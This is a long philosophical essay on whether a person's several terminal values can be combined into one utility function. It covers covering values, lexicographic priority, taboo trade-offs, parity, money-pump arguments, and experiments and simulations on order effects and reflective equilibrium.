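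Ruth Chang's work gives the best reason for thinking that a combination of values is more than a name. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, describes her example of a philosophy department choosing between a highly original candidate who knows little about the history of philosophy and a completely unoriginal one who has slightly more feeling for it. The department should clearly appoint the original candidate, and the natural reason is that she has more philosophical talent. Chang calls philosophical talent a "covering value". Its parts include originality and historical sensitivity, and it determines how much each of them counts. In *'All Things Considered'*, Chang argues that when people call one option better all things considered, the phrase stands for a covering value, which sometimes has no name. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, she adds that the values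 that combine a person's moral duties with her own interests are usually nameless, which makes them easy to overlook.

According to Blum, most pluralists have agreed with monists that any common standard for comparing values would have to be a more fundamental "super-value". Chang, one of the few who disagree, thinks the values being compared can be fundamental even though a covering value includes them all.

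James Okapal disputes Ruth Chang's arguments that every rational choice depends on a covering value. But even if she is right, her view wouldn't help blacktrance. In her example, the department wants originality as part of philosophical talent, not as a means to it. And someone choosing a holiday or deciding whether to tell a lie would need a different covering value, so one person would use many.

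### Aristotle's final end

The idea of one end that includes several goods is much older than utility theory. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people want everything else for the sake of one highest end, which he called *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". Some critics accuse him of mistakenly inferring that all chains of purposes end in the same place from the fact that every chain ends somewhere. Scholars disagree about whether he made this mistake.

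In 1965 the philosopher W. F. R. Hardie distinguished two things that Aristotle might have meant. A dominant end is a single supreme good, and late in the book Aristotle seems to give this place to contemplation. An inclusive end is a life that contains several goods in the right arrangement. The main evidence for this reading is in Book I, where Aristotle says that we choose honour, pleasure and understanding both for themselves and for the sake of *eudaimonia*. He adds that *eudaimonia* is not one good among others, because if it were, adding even a small good to it would produce something better.

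J. L. Ackrill, who defended the inclusive reading in 1974, used the example of golf on holiday to explain how someone can want a thing both for itself and for the sake of something else. A man can play golf for the sake of a good holiday because the golf is part of what makes the holiday good, whereas buying a plane ticket is a means to the holiday.

On the inclusive reading, a person can have one final end and several terminal values. Hannah's final end would be a good life, and time with her friends would be part of it. A utility function with several terms is a rough model of such an end, though it doesn't show how the activities fit together into a life. Even the dominant reading isn't quite the monism blacktrance had in mind. If contemplation is the supreme good, people can still choose honour both for itself and for the sake of contemplation.

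### Regret

Stocker and Williams argued that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly, as Hannah might after picking the option with the highest utility. They took this as evidence for pluralism. Heathwood explains the argument with two cases. In Stocker's case, someone can either lie on a beach, which would be very pleasant, or discuss philosophy, which would improve her understanding a little. The beach would give her the better day, but she may feel that she is missing something. In the other case, someone chooses a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one. Regretting the medium one would be senseless, because the large one contains everything it had to offer. According to the argument, if only one thing had value, every choice would be like the choice of milkshakes.

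In a 1996 article, the philosopher Thomas Hurka replied that people can regret the loss of one good even if the good they chose was of the same kind. Suppose someone can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another. She should give the ten, but she can reasonably regret that the other person got nothing, because the ten units don't include the five he would have had. Answering critics of the article, Hurka (1996) gives two more kinds of example. One is a choice between a greater pleasure at one time and a lesser one at another. The other is between pleasures that feel different, such as the pleasure of eating bagels and the lesser pleasure of discussing philosophy. He thinks we should care about good things in proportion to how good they are, so we should care somewhat about the lesser one even when we can't have it.

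Stocker (1996) agreed that regret was reasonable in such cases but said that they involved several values. His example was a parent who gives most of his free time to a sick child and regrets neglecting the child's brother. Each child matters separately, so for Stocker they count as separate values. But he couldn't see how it would be rational to regret enjoying a film at one cinema when he could have had exactly the same enjoyment at another. He also warned that a clever theorist could make any theory look monistic by moving its differences from its list of goods to its rule for deciding what to do. For example, she might say that only pleasure is good but that the pleasure of one's own children counts more.

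If Stocker is right, each person's happiness is a separate value, even when we only compare the happiness of bald people with that of people with hair. The example would then support the other commenter more than it first seemed to, because it would show people easily combining many values. But this is an odd way to count, since happiness seems to be good for the same reason whoever has it, and Hurka calls a theory monistic if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good. He adds that a concern for how happiness is distributed might just show that people value equality as well as happiness.

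McIntyre (1996) raised a different objection. As Hurka reports it, someone who regrets the five units because they would have been better for one person is ignoring what she knows about the other person. Hurka answers that if this is an error, pluralists make it too, since a pluralist who regrets missing the discussion because it would have been better for her understanding is ignoring the pleasure of the beach. Hooker (1996) thought Hurka's case against the argument from regret was conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt this. On a theory that counts only the total amount of pleasure, nothing of moral importance is missing when the larger amount goes to someone else, so the regret would have to be of some other kind.

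Hurka seems right that regret doesn't reveal how many values a person has. A hedonist who chose the beach over a good discussion could still miss the very different pleasure of the discussion. But regret does show that people can settle a conflict and still care about what they gave up.

### What fixes the weights

The weight of a value depends on the units used to measure it. If Hannah measured knowledge in units half as large, she would have twice as many of them, and its weight would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 without any change in what she cared about. For the same reason, "friendship matters more than knowledge" is incomplete unless we say how much of each. Most people would probably give up a trivial fact for an evening with a friend, but many would give up the evening to learn how to read.

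Once we have chosen the amounts, we can use Keeney and Raiffa's method to find the weights from Hannah's preferences. We ask her to compare a guarantee of full friendship and no knowledge with a gamble that gives her both in full or neither. If she is indifferent when her chance of getting both is 60%, the weight of friendship is 0.6. We then ask the same question about full knowledge and no friendship. If her answer is 40%, the weights add up to 1, and a weighted sum may fit. If it is 30%, they add up to 0.9, and the function needs an extra term for having both.

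We can learn Hannah's weights this way, but not whether they are right. A hedonist can be mistaken about her weights, because for her 0.6 and 0.4 are the amounts of pleasure that friendship and knowledge produce. Hannah needs some other way to check hers. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, she can't use the strength of her urges, because it is a poor guide to what she values.

Mill said that moralists who do without a single standard have to suppose that we know by instinct both what our principles are and how to rank them. He objected that even if this were true, the instinct would guide us only in morality and not in the rest of life. Many pluralists appeal instead to what Aristotle called practical wisdom, a trained judgement about particular cases that isn't limited to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this can sound like magical vision unless pluralists explain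 how it works.

Chang thinks the covering value fixes the weights of the values it covers, as philosophical talent fixes the weights of originality and historical sensitivity. This is plausible for philosophical talent, because philosophers have a fairly clear idea of what it involves. Chang's view is less helpful to Hannah. If the value that covers friendship and knowledge has no name, and she can learn about it only by judging how the two compare, she can't use it to check those judgements.

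Hannah can at least check that her weights are consistent. If she skips dinner with friends on Monday to learn a little, but refuses to skip a similar dinner on Tuesday to learn a great deal, either the dinners differed in a way that mattered to her or she has made a mistake. This partly answers Mill's worry that people without an umpire will follow their own partialities. If Hannah decides in advance roughly how much study an evening with her friends is worth, it will be harder for her to change the rate whenever it suits her.

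Many sets of weights would pass this check, so Hannah can't choose among them by consistency alone. A hedonist has the same difficulty weighing pleasure against pain. Hannah might also be unable to say what chance of having both would be as good as friendship alone, or she might insist that only certainty would do. If either is still true after she thinks it over, her preferences don't fit a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

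## When values cannot be combined in one function

Several values can't always take the place of one in a utility function, though the other commenter told blacktrance that they can. Hannah may value friendship so far above knowledge that no gain in knowledge makes up for any loss of friendship. Or she may be unable to rank a certain amount of friendship against a certain amount of knowledge. In either case, no choice of weights will represent her preferences, however carefully she has thought about them.

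### Strict priority

Suppose Hannah ranks lives by how much friendship they contain and looks at knowledge only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries use the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents them if both values vary continuously. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof, which needs only two levels of knowledge, 1 and 2:

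1. Suppose there is a function u that gives higher numbers to the combinations Hannah prefers.
2. At any level of friendship f, she prefers more knowledge, so u(f, 2) is greater than u(f, 1). There is an interval between these two numbers.
3. At any higher level of friendship g, she prefers even the lower level of knowledge to anything at f, so u(g, 1) is greater than u(f, 2). The interval for g therefore lies entirely above the interval for f.
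4. Every interval contains a fraction, because there is a fraction between any two different numbers. If we pick one from each interval, every level of friendship gets a fraction of its own.
5. But we can put all the fractions in a numbered list, and no such list can hold all the real numbers. There are too few fractions to go round, so u can't exist.

The proof fails if friendship comes in steps. According to *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020), a function exists exactly when we could list all the levels of every value except the least important one. If Hannah counts friendship in whole evenings, n, and has k units of knowledge, then n + k/(k + 1) represents her preferences. The second term is always less than 1, so no amount of knowledge makes up for a lost evening. Debreu's result might therefore seem to have no practical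 importance, since nobody can measure friendship to infinitely many decimal places.

The problem returns when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Hannah must choose between three units of knowledge for certain and a coin toss that could win her an evening with friends. The function gives the knowledge an expected utility of 0.75 and the coin toss 0.5, so it favours the knowledge. If she prefers any chance of an evening to any amount of knowledge, that ranking is wrong, and no other function will do better. The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition requires some chance of an evening to be exactly as good to her as the knowledge, but she prefers every chance above zero to the knowledge, and the knowledge to a zero chance.

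*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains Melvin Hausner's 1954 result that people who meet the other conditions but not continuity can still compare lotteries by expected utility, except that each utility is a list of numbers instead of a single number. They compare the first entries, and move to the next only if those are equal. Hannah can therefore include both values in one consistent ranking. The coin toss is worth (0.5, 0) to her and the knowledge (0, 3), and she chooses the coin toss because 0.5 is more than 0.

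This ranking would be hard to live by. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what people with strict priorities should do when they aren't certain that the higher value is at stake. If even the smallest chance counts, as it does on Hausner's approach, Hannah should hardly ever read, because some other activity is nearly always very slightly more likely to help a friendship. If only certainty counts, the priority will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

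She could instead ignore chances below some threshold, but then her verdicts on single acts can conflict with her verdict on all of them together. In Huemer's example, a donor has $20,000 and thinks that an artistic masterpiece outranks any amount of poverty relief. Two struggling artists each need $10,000. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each artist has a 9% chance of producing a masterpiece with the money. Neither gift reaches the threshold, so the donor should help the poor instead. But if the artists' chances are independent, the chance of at least one masterpiece is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so the donor should support both.

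Strict priority also brings Hannah closer to blacktrance's view than a weighted sum does. If she puts even tiny chances of friendship first, she will behave almost exactly like someone who values nothing else. Knowledge may still be a terminal value for her, but it will hardly ever affect what she does.

### Taboo trade-offs

Many people talk as if some of their values had strict priority. One commenter thought values come in several layers of sacredness, and each layer feels as though it should always override the ones below. Blacktrance replied that no values are sacred.

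Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important and therefore not to be compared with ordinary values. In their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected those with consistent views: 12 libertarians, 34 liberals, 30 conservatives and 14 socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine illegal trades, including buying votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a 7-point index of moral outrage, the ordinary purchases averaged 2.68 and the illegal trades 4.48, although the illegal trades hardly bothered the libertarians.

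The researchers also asked the students whether they would help fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who had just read about the forbidden trades were more willing to help than liberals who hadn't yet done so (5.68 against 4.35 out of 7), and conservatives showed a similar difference. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. They suggest that merely thinking about such trades makes people feel contaminated, but acknowledge that the list may also have made the threat seem more real.

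In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In some versions he had to choose between saving Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, and spending the $1,000,000 on equipment and salaries. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off. In others he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, which they call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. He decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. The average outrage, from 1 to 7, was:

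| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |

People thought much worse of Robert when he hesitated over the money, even if he then saved Johnny, but they thought better of him when he hesitated between two children. This makes sense if they expect him to give a child's life strict priority over money, since he would then have nothing to think about. Tetlock and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that some relationships partly consist in refusing to make certain comparisons. On this view, a father who works out what price he would take for his daughter has already failed her, however high the price.

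But these are judgements about other people, and Tetlock and colleagues note that what people choose may not match what they say about sacred values. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested how firmly people hold such values themselves. Interviewers asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. In 57% of cases, the students said that no benefit could ever justify the act. When asked to try to think of a benefit that would, the students thought of one for about half of the acts they had ruled out, but they changed only about 10% of their original answers.

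In a second study, 50 people could choose from a list of exceptions. In 38% of cases, they said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. In later experiments, fewer people treated a value as absolute when the harm to it was small or unlikely. We would expect this from Huemer's argument, since a priority that applies to every tiny risk is unbearable. Baron and Leshner suggest that people who say they would never trade life for money may not have thought of crossing a street to pick up a large cheque.

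The other evidence is mixed. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as a routine or a tragic one. But the experiments in *Protected Values* found that people with strong protected values were unaffected by how researchers framed a choice, while people with few were easily swayed. We also know little about what people do when something sacred is really at stake, because experimenters usually can't make the outcomes real (Berns, Bell and colleagues 2012, *The price of your soul*).

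Blacktrance is wrong if the claim is that nobody treats any value as sacred. The claim is more plausible if it is about what reflection would support, because strict priority has bad consequences under risk and people seem to relax it when the risk is small. Someone who accepts this might still refuse to discuss selling her vote. Utilitarians since Mill have thought that people should sometimes follow a rule without exceptions because they are bad at recognising the real exceptions. A value that loses its strict priority also remains a value and only becomes easier to combine with the others.

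### Options that Hannah cannot rank

Under strict priority, Hannah can at least tell which of two options is better. Suppose she is choosing between a job near her friends and a research post abroad, and after long thought she finds neither better than the other. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the local job would make it better than the research post. But when the local employer adds £200 to the salary, the job is clearly better than it was, and Hannah still doesn't find it better than the research post.

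Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. The £200 didn't, so they weren't equal. If neither was better, then they were either incomparable or stood in some other relation.

One could object that Hannah just doesn't know which job is better, which is plausible because so much about jobs is uncertain. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Chang answers with a case in which ignorance is harder to believe. A woman tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the original but not better than the coffee. She could hardly be mistaken about this, since the question is only how they taste to her. John Broome's alternative explanation is that "better than" is vague. If so, there may be no fact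 about whether the coffee is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thin hair is bald.

Chang thinks the options in such cases are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. She imagines a very bad painter, Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and then a series of painters, each slightly better than the one before, that ends with Michelangelo. Such a small improvement shouldn't turn a painter who can be compared with Mozart into one who can't. Since Talentlessi is comparable with Mozart, Michelangelo must be too. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better and they aren't equal, they are on a par.

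The argument resembles the puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but if we keep going, no heap is left. So we may reasonably doubt that comparability survives every step from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Still, Chang's view fits the experience of hard choices better than plain incomparability does. People who agonise over two careers don't usually feel that there is no rational way to compare them, as they might if asked whether the number seven is better than a teapot.

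### A set of functions in place of one

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied utility theory without assuming that people can rank every pair of options. He showed that, under suitable conditions, a function can still give a higher number to whichever of two options a person prefers. But it also gives different numbers to some options she doesn't rank, so we can't recover her preferences from it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of functions. A person prefers one lottery to another, or is indifferent between them, exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as much expected utility as the second.

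To see how this works, suppose we look for Hannah's weight on friendship with Keeney and Raiffa's gamble between both goods and neither. Perhaps she would take the gamble if its chance of success was above 60% and refuse it if the chance was below 40%, but has no settled preference in between. Instead of a single weight for friendship, she has every weight w from 0.4 to 0.6, and each gives a function:

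U = w·f + (1 − w)·k.

| Weight on friendship | 10 units of friendship | 10.5 units of friendship | 10 units of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.3 | 4 |

The functions rank 10 units of friendship and 10 units of knowledge differently, so Hannah doesn't rank them. The functions still differ when we raise the friendship to 10.5 units, even though they all rank 10.5 units of friendship above 10. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Friendship would have to reach 15 units to outrank 10 units of knowledge, because 0.4 × 15 = 6, or drop to about 6.7 to rank below them.

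Hannah can still rank many options. For example, six units of each good are worth 6 whatever the weight, so she prefers that combination to 10 units of either good alone. The set of weights doesn't settle whether the unranked options are incomparable, on a par or vaguely related. Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested that two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. On that reading, every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a reasonable way for her to balance friendship and knowledge.

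Later mathematicians have studied how far this approach extends. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a version in which preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions if and only if the preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and meet a particular continuity condition. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) goes further and proves theorems like Harsanyi's about combining several rankings, while allowing for both strict priority and gaps. So the other commenter was wrong to suggest that several values can always be combined in a single function, but people whose values can't be can still have orderly preferences.

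### Money pumps

The main argument that Hannah ought to fill the gaps in her preferences is that they could lead her to a sure loss. Suppose she has 10.5 units of friendship and is offered 10 units of knowledge in exchange. She doesn't rank the two, so she can accept without going against her preferences. She is then offered 10 units of friendship for the knowledge, and she can accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with 10 units of friendship when she could have kept 10.5.

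Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump, because a trader could repeat it and profit each time. This one is weaker than the usual money pump, which is used against people with circular preferences. Someone who prefers the theatre to a lecture, the lecture to a party and the party to the theatre wants to make every exchange. Hannah has no preference for either exchange and could refuse. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson argues that her preferences are still at fault, since they permit choices that are certain to leave her worse off.

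Elliott Thornley replied in the essay "There Are No Coherence Theorems" (2023) that a person with gaps can protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Hannah turned down 10.5 units of friendship in the first exchange, so she should keep her knowledge and refuse the second, which offers only ten. She can follow this rule without ranking friendship against knowledge.

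Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because they make a choice depend on options that are no longer available. Two people who have 10 units of knowledge each and face the same offer might have to respond differently because of what they gave up last week. He thinks a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Thornley doesn't accept this principle for people with incomplete preferences. Hannah loses nothing by violating it, and the point of the argument was supposed to be avoiding losses. It also seems natural to take into account what one has turned down. If a woman gave up a good flat to live abroad, she has a reason not to come home to a slightly worse one, and she wouldn't have that reason if she had never owned the first flat.

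Thornley's rule is harder to follow over many separate choices. Suppose Hannah can take a course on Monday that would gain her 12 units of knowledge and lose her 10 of friendship, and another on Tuesday that would gain her 8 units of knowledge for the same loss of friendship. Her preferences permit her to take or refuse either. If she refuses Monday's course and takes Tuesday's, she gains 8 units of knowledge when she could have gained 12 for the same loss. To avoid this, she has to apply the rule to her whole plan for the week and refuse Tuesday's course because she has already refused a better one.

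If she does this consistently, her choices will narrow the gap. At first, the least knowledge she might accept for 10 units of friendship could be anything from about 6.7 to 15 units. Refusing 12 rules out accepting less. If she later accepts 13, she can't refuse more. After enough offers, she will act almost like someone with one fixed weight. But she won't have discovered that friendship was worth that much all along, because she could just as reasonably have refused 14 and accepted 15.

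So money pumps give Hannah a reason to make her choices consistent, and perhaps to settle on a rate in advance. They are a weaker reason to think that she had overlooked a fact about which job was better. They also don't support blacktrance's position. If the argument for complete preferences succeeds, Hannah should have a single utility function, but that function can give weight to both friendship and knowledge.

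### Whether more reflection would close the gaps

Two people argued about this in another LessWrong discussion. One claimed that only people's stated preferences can be inconsistent, not their actual preferences. On this view, someone who feels torn has a weighted utility function but hasn't yet faced some of the considerations that go into it. If she keeps examining them, she will arrive at a single consistent set of preferences.

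The other replied that their own reflection had shown the opposite. They agreed that circular preferences would be irrational, but saw good reasons to reject each of the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Their preferences violated at least independence and continuity, and had stayed that way for years. They asked how much reflection would be enough, and how anyone could check, if someone objected that they hadn't reflected enough.

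One person's report is weak evidence about what most people would find, and people can be wrong about their own preferences. But the claim was that reflection necessarily produces a consistent set, so a single real exception would refute it. If its defender treats every apparent exception as unfinished reflection, no report could count against the claim, and we have no reason to believe it. The commenter's view can be challenged too, since anyone who violates continuity because of a strict priority still has to answer Huemer's problem about risk, and might give up the priority after thinking about the two artists.

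Some failures to combine values are therefore signs that a person hasn't finished reflecting. The students who withdrew an absolute rule when they thought of a counterexample had evidently not considered that case before. Other failures may last however long a person thinks, because there is nothing more to find out. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, Hannah could reflect perfectly and still have no single weight.

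A failure to fit one function also doesn't show that someone has more than one value. Huemer mentions Stuart Rachels's view that a moment of ecstasy is better than any length of mild pleasure, and people often read Mill as giving the higher pleasures the same kind of priority over the lower ones. A hedonist who agreed with either would have lexicographic preferences about pleasure alone. A hedonist's preferences could also have gaps. She might be unable to say how many hours of bliss would make up for an hour of kidney stones, and adding five minutes of bliss might not help her decide.

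Gaps seem more likely between things that are good for different reasons, such as friendship and knowledge, which are often harder to compare than two amounts of money. This gives pluralism some support, though not much, because vagueness or ignorance could explain many of the same cases. Removing the failures through reflection wouldn't favour monism either. If Hannah gave up a strict priority for friendship, knowledge would begin to influence more of her choices. If she closed a gap by settling on a weight, she would still have two values and would have decided how much each counts.

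## Whether reflection ends in the same place

If reflection only reveals a single terminal value that Hannah already had, she should find the same one whichever thought experiments she considers first. The commenter who argued with blacktrance doubted this, and suspected that they had become a consequentialist partly because they encountered the trolley problem before the transplant case. Experimenters can test this by giving different people the same cases in different orders.

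### Order effects among philosophers

Until the early 2010s, nearly all experiments of this kind tested people with no training in philosophy, so philosophers could answer that experts would be harder to sway. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this the expertise defence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested how the order of moral cases affected the judgements of professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as anyone else's. It also seemed to change their principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who saw the case of diverting a trolley before the case of pushing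 a man in front of one, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the cases in the reverse order.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was to switch the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it would kill one person. The other was either to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path or to drop someone there through a trapdoor. The last column of the table gives the change divided by the spread of people's ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

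| Act | Average rating when met first | Average rating when met second | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop someone | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push the hiker | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People who began with the switch rated both acts in their pair more favorably, which fits the commenter's story about becoming a consequentialist. But order affected the switch much more than the push, so it also changed how often people rated the two the same: 24% did when the switch came first, and 45% when the push came first. For the switch and the trapdoor, the figures were 46% when the switch came first and 70% when the trapdoor did.

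These percentages are relevant to how many values people hold, as well as which ones. Someone who rates the two acts the same can explain both ratings with one principle, such as "count the lives" or "never kill", while someone who rates them differently needs a further consideration to explain the difference. So the order of two short stories can affect whether a person seems to need one principle or two, and there is no better reason to treat one order as correct than the other.

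Blacktrance's answer to the problem of order was to be careful. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half their participants to do this. They told them to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but order influenced them just as much. They were also less likely to rate the two acts the same (39% against 54%). The extra thought therefore led people to draw more distinctions, the opposite of what we would expect if reflection quickly simplified their values.

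Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, who called themselves experts on it, or who said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethics specialists, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

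Philosophers were also sensitive to wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one with a 1/4 chance of saving everybody. Other participants read the same choice, or a similar one about a nuclear accident, described by how many people would die. Of the philosophers who read the "saved" wording first, 32% preferred the gamble, compared with 79% of those who read the "die" wording first.

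The evidence about principles is weaker. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch first, and 62% after seeing it second, so the large difference found in 2012 had disappeared. But which scenario philosophers read did affect their views on another principle. Of those who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming someone at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Order therefore seems to change people's verdicts on cases, but only sometimes the principles they accept.

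A defender of reflection can also point out that two minutes is a short time. Someone who went back to the cases for years, in many different orders, might stop being influenced by which came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their result surprising, and are still inclined to believe that enough expertise would protect people from order effects. But blacktrance would need evidence of this, because the usual remedies of training, familiarity and slow thought made no detectable difference.

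### Simulated reflection

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested whether people who start with different judgements end up agreeing. He ran computer simulations of the formal model that left Nora with kindness as her only principle. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions, for a total of 26,000 set-ups. He then looked at those that reached full equilibrium, where no other position scores higher and the person's theory implies exactly the sentences she accepts.

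Of the 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (77%) reached only one. In the other 3,181, the same person with the same starting judgements could have reached different equilibria, because two changes sometimes scored equally well and the computer chose between them at random. Real people's results can also vary with the order in which they meet cases, but the simulated people consider all seven sentences at once.

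Agreement was much rarer when people had different starting points. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one possible outcome, and the two outcomes matched in 648 of those pairs (27%).

Freivogel also used a looser standard, under which two positions are compatible if someone could accept everything in both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this increase came from people making their own views consistent rather than moving closer to each other, because a random starting position often contradicts itself, and a position that contradicts itself isn't compatible with anything. Another measure, which doesn't depend on consistency, compares the two positions sentence by sentence. Average similarity on this measure rose from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reflection therefore brought people somewhat closer, but more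 than two thirds of the pairs still contradicted each other at the end.

Freivogel thinks systematicity, the reward for theories that imply a lot from few principles, explains most of the agreement. Not many theories do well on this measure, so people who care about it choose from a shorter list and are less likely to choose theories that conflict. He ran the simulations again with other weights, and also counted how many different endings were possible when people started from every position the seven sentences allow:

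| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same ending | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end | Typical number of endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |

The top and bottom rows differ in both systematicity and faithfulness, which ties people to the judgements they started with, so they support him less strongly than they seem to. The other rows are more useful because faithfulness stays at 0.10. As systematicity rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the number of endings falls, but people are no more likely to agree. They agree more often only when systematicity reaches 0.55. His explanation is plausible, though the effect is less regular than the top and bottom rows suggest.

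With the weights in the bottom row, which left Nora with a single principle, about two thirds of pairs still ended up with different principles. So a preference for simplicity strong enough to leave someone with one principle needn't leave other people with the same one.

Freivogel found that reflective equilibrium rules out a great deal, although critics sometimes complain that it would let people justify anything. With his usual weights, the 2,186 possible starting positions led to about 22 different endpoints. But for every sentence, some endpoint included it and another included its negation. If one of the sentences were "honesty matters for its own sake", reflection would rule out most combinations of views about honesty and still leave that question open. He concludes that more than one endpoint can be justified, a kind of pluralism about justification that is separate from value pluralism.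 Two hedonists could accept it if they had reached hedonism for different reasons and still disagreed about the details.

### Ten people reflecting separately

People usually meet moral cases one at a time and decide some before hearing of others. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates ten people who reflect in this way. Each case has five features that are either present or absent. Each person's rule consists of a central example and a limit on how far a case may differ from it.

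An example with four features shows how such people's views can diverge. Suppose Asha and Ben are working out which lies are acceptable, and four things count in a lie's favour: it spares someone's feelings, it concerns something trivial, the listener won't act on it, and the listener would forgive it. Both take a lie with all four features as their central example, and an acceptable lie may lack one of them.

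Then they consider telling a friend that her awful haircut looks good. This spares her feelings and concerns something trivial, but she will act on it by getting the same haircut again, and she wouldn't forgive it. The lie differs from the central example in two respects, so the rule forbids it. Yet both feel that it is acceptable. In the model, they have four options:

- ignore the feeling and follow the rule;
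- allow lies to differ from the central example in two respects;
- change the central example;
- put the case off until later.

Suppose both change the central example as little as possible. Asha's new example is a lie that the listener won't act on but wouldn't forgive. Ben's is a lie that the listener will act on but would forgive. Both now accept the lie about the haircut, since it differs from each new example in only one respect. But Asha and Ben now disagree about six of the 16 possible combinations of the four features, even though they started with the same rule, had the same feeling about the same case and made no mistakes.

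In the simulations, ten people who started with different rules usually finished with nearly ten different rules. They ended closer together if they all started with the same rule, but the more cases they had feelings about, the further they spread out. This is because each feeling can conflict with the rule, and different people may resolve the conflict differently. In science, by contrast, more observations usually bring people together. The ten came close to agreement when they shared a starting rule, an order of cases, a ranking of the features, the same number of feelings and the same habits for dealing with conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people share all of these.

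They also gave some groups feelings that followed a pattern, so that people were inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain feature. This might represent a shared sense that a lie is acceptable only if it spares someone's feelings. The pattern led to more agreement when people had feelings about only a few cases, but made no noticeable difference when they had feelings about many.

Some of this divergence arises because the simulated people never reopen a case they have decided, a simplification made because some of them might otherwise reflect forever. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that realistic complications would only make equilibrium harder to reach. That may be true for each person separately, but the ban on reopening cases probably gives early decisions more influence than they have in life. Without the ban, Ben could look back after a hundred cases, see that his decision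 about the haircut had been a coin toss, and try the alternative.

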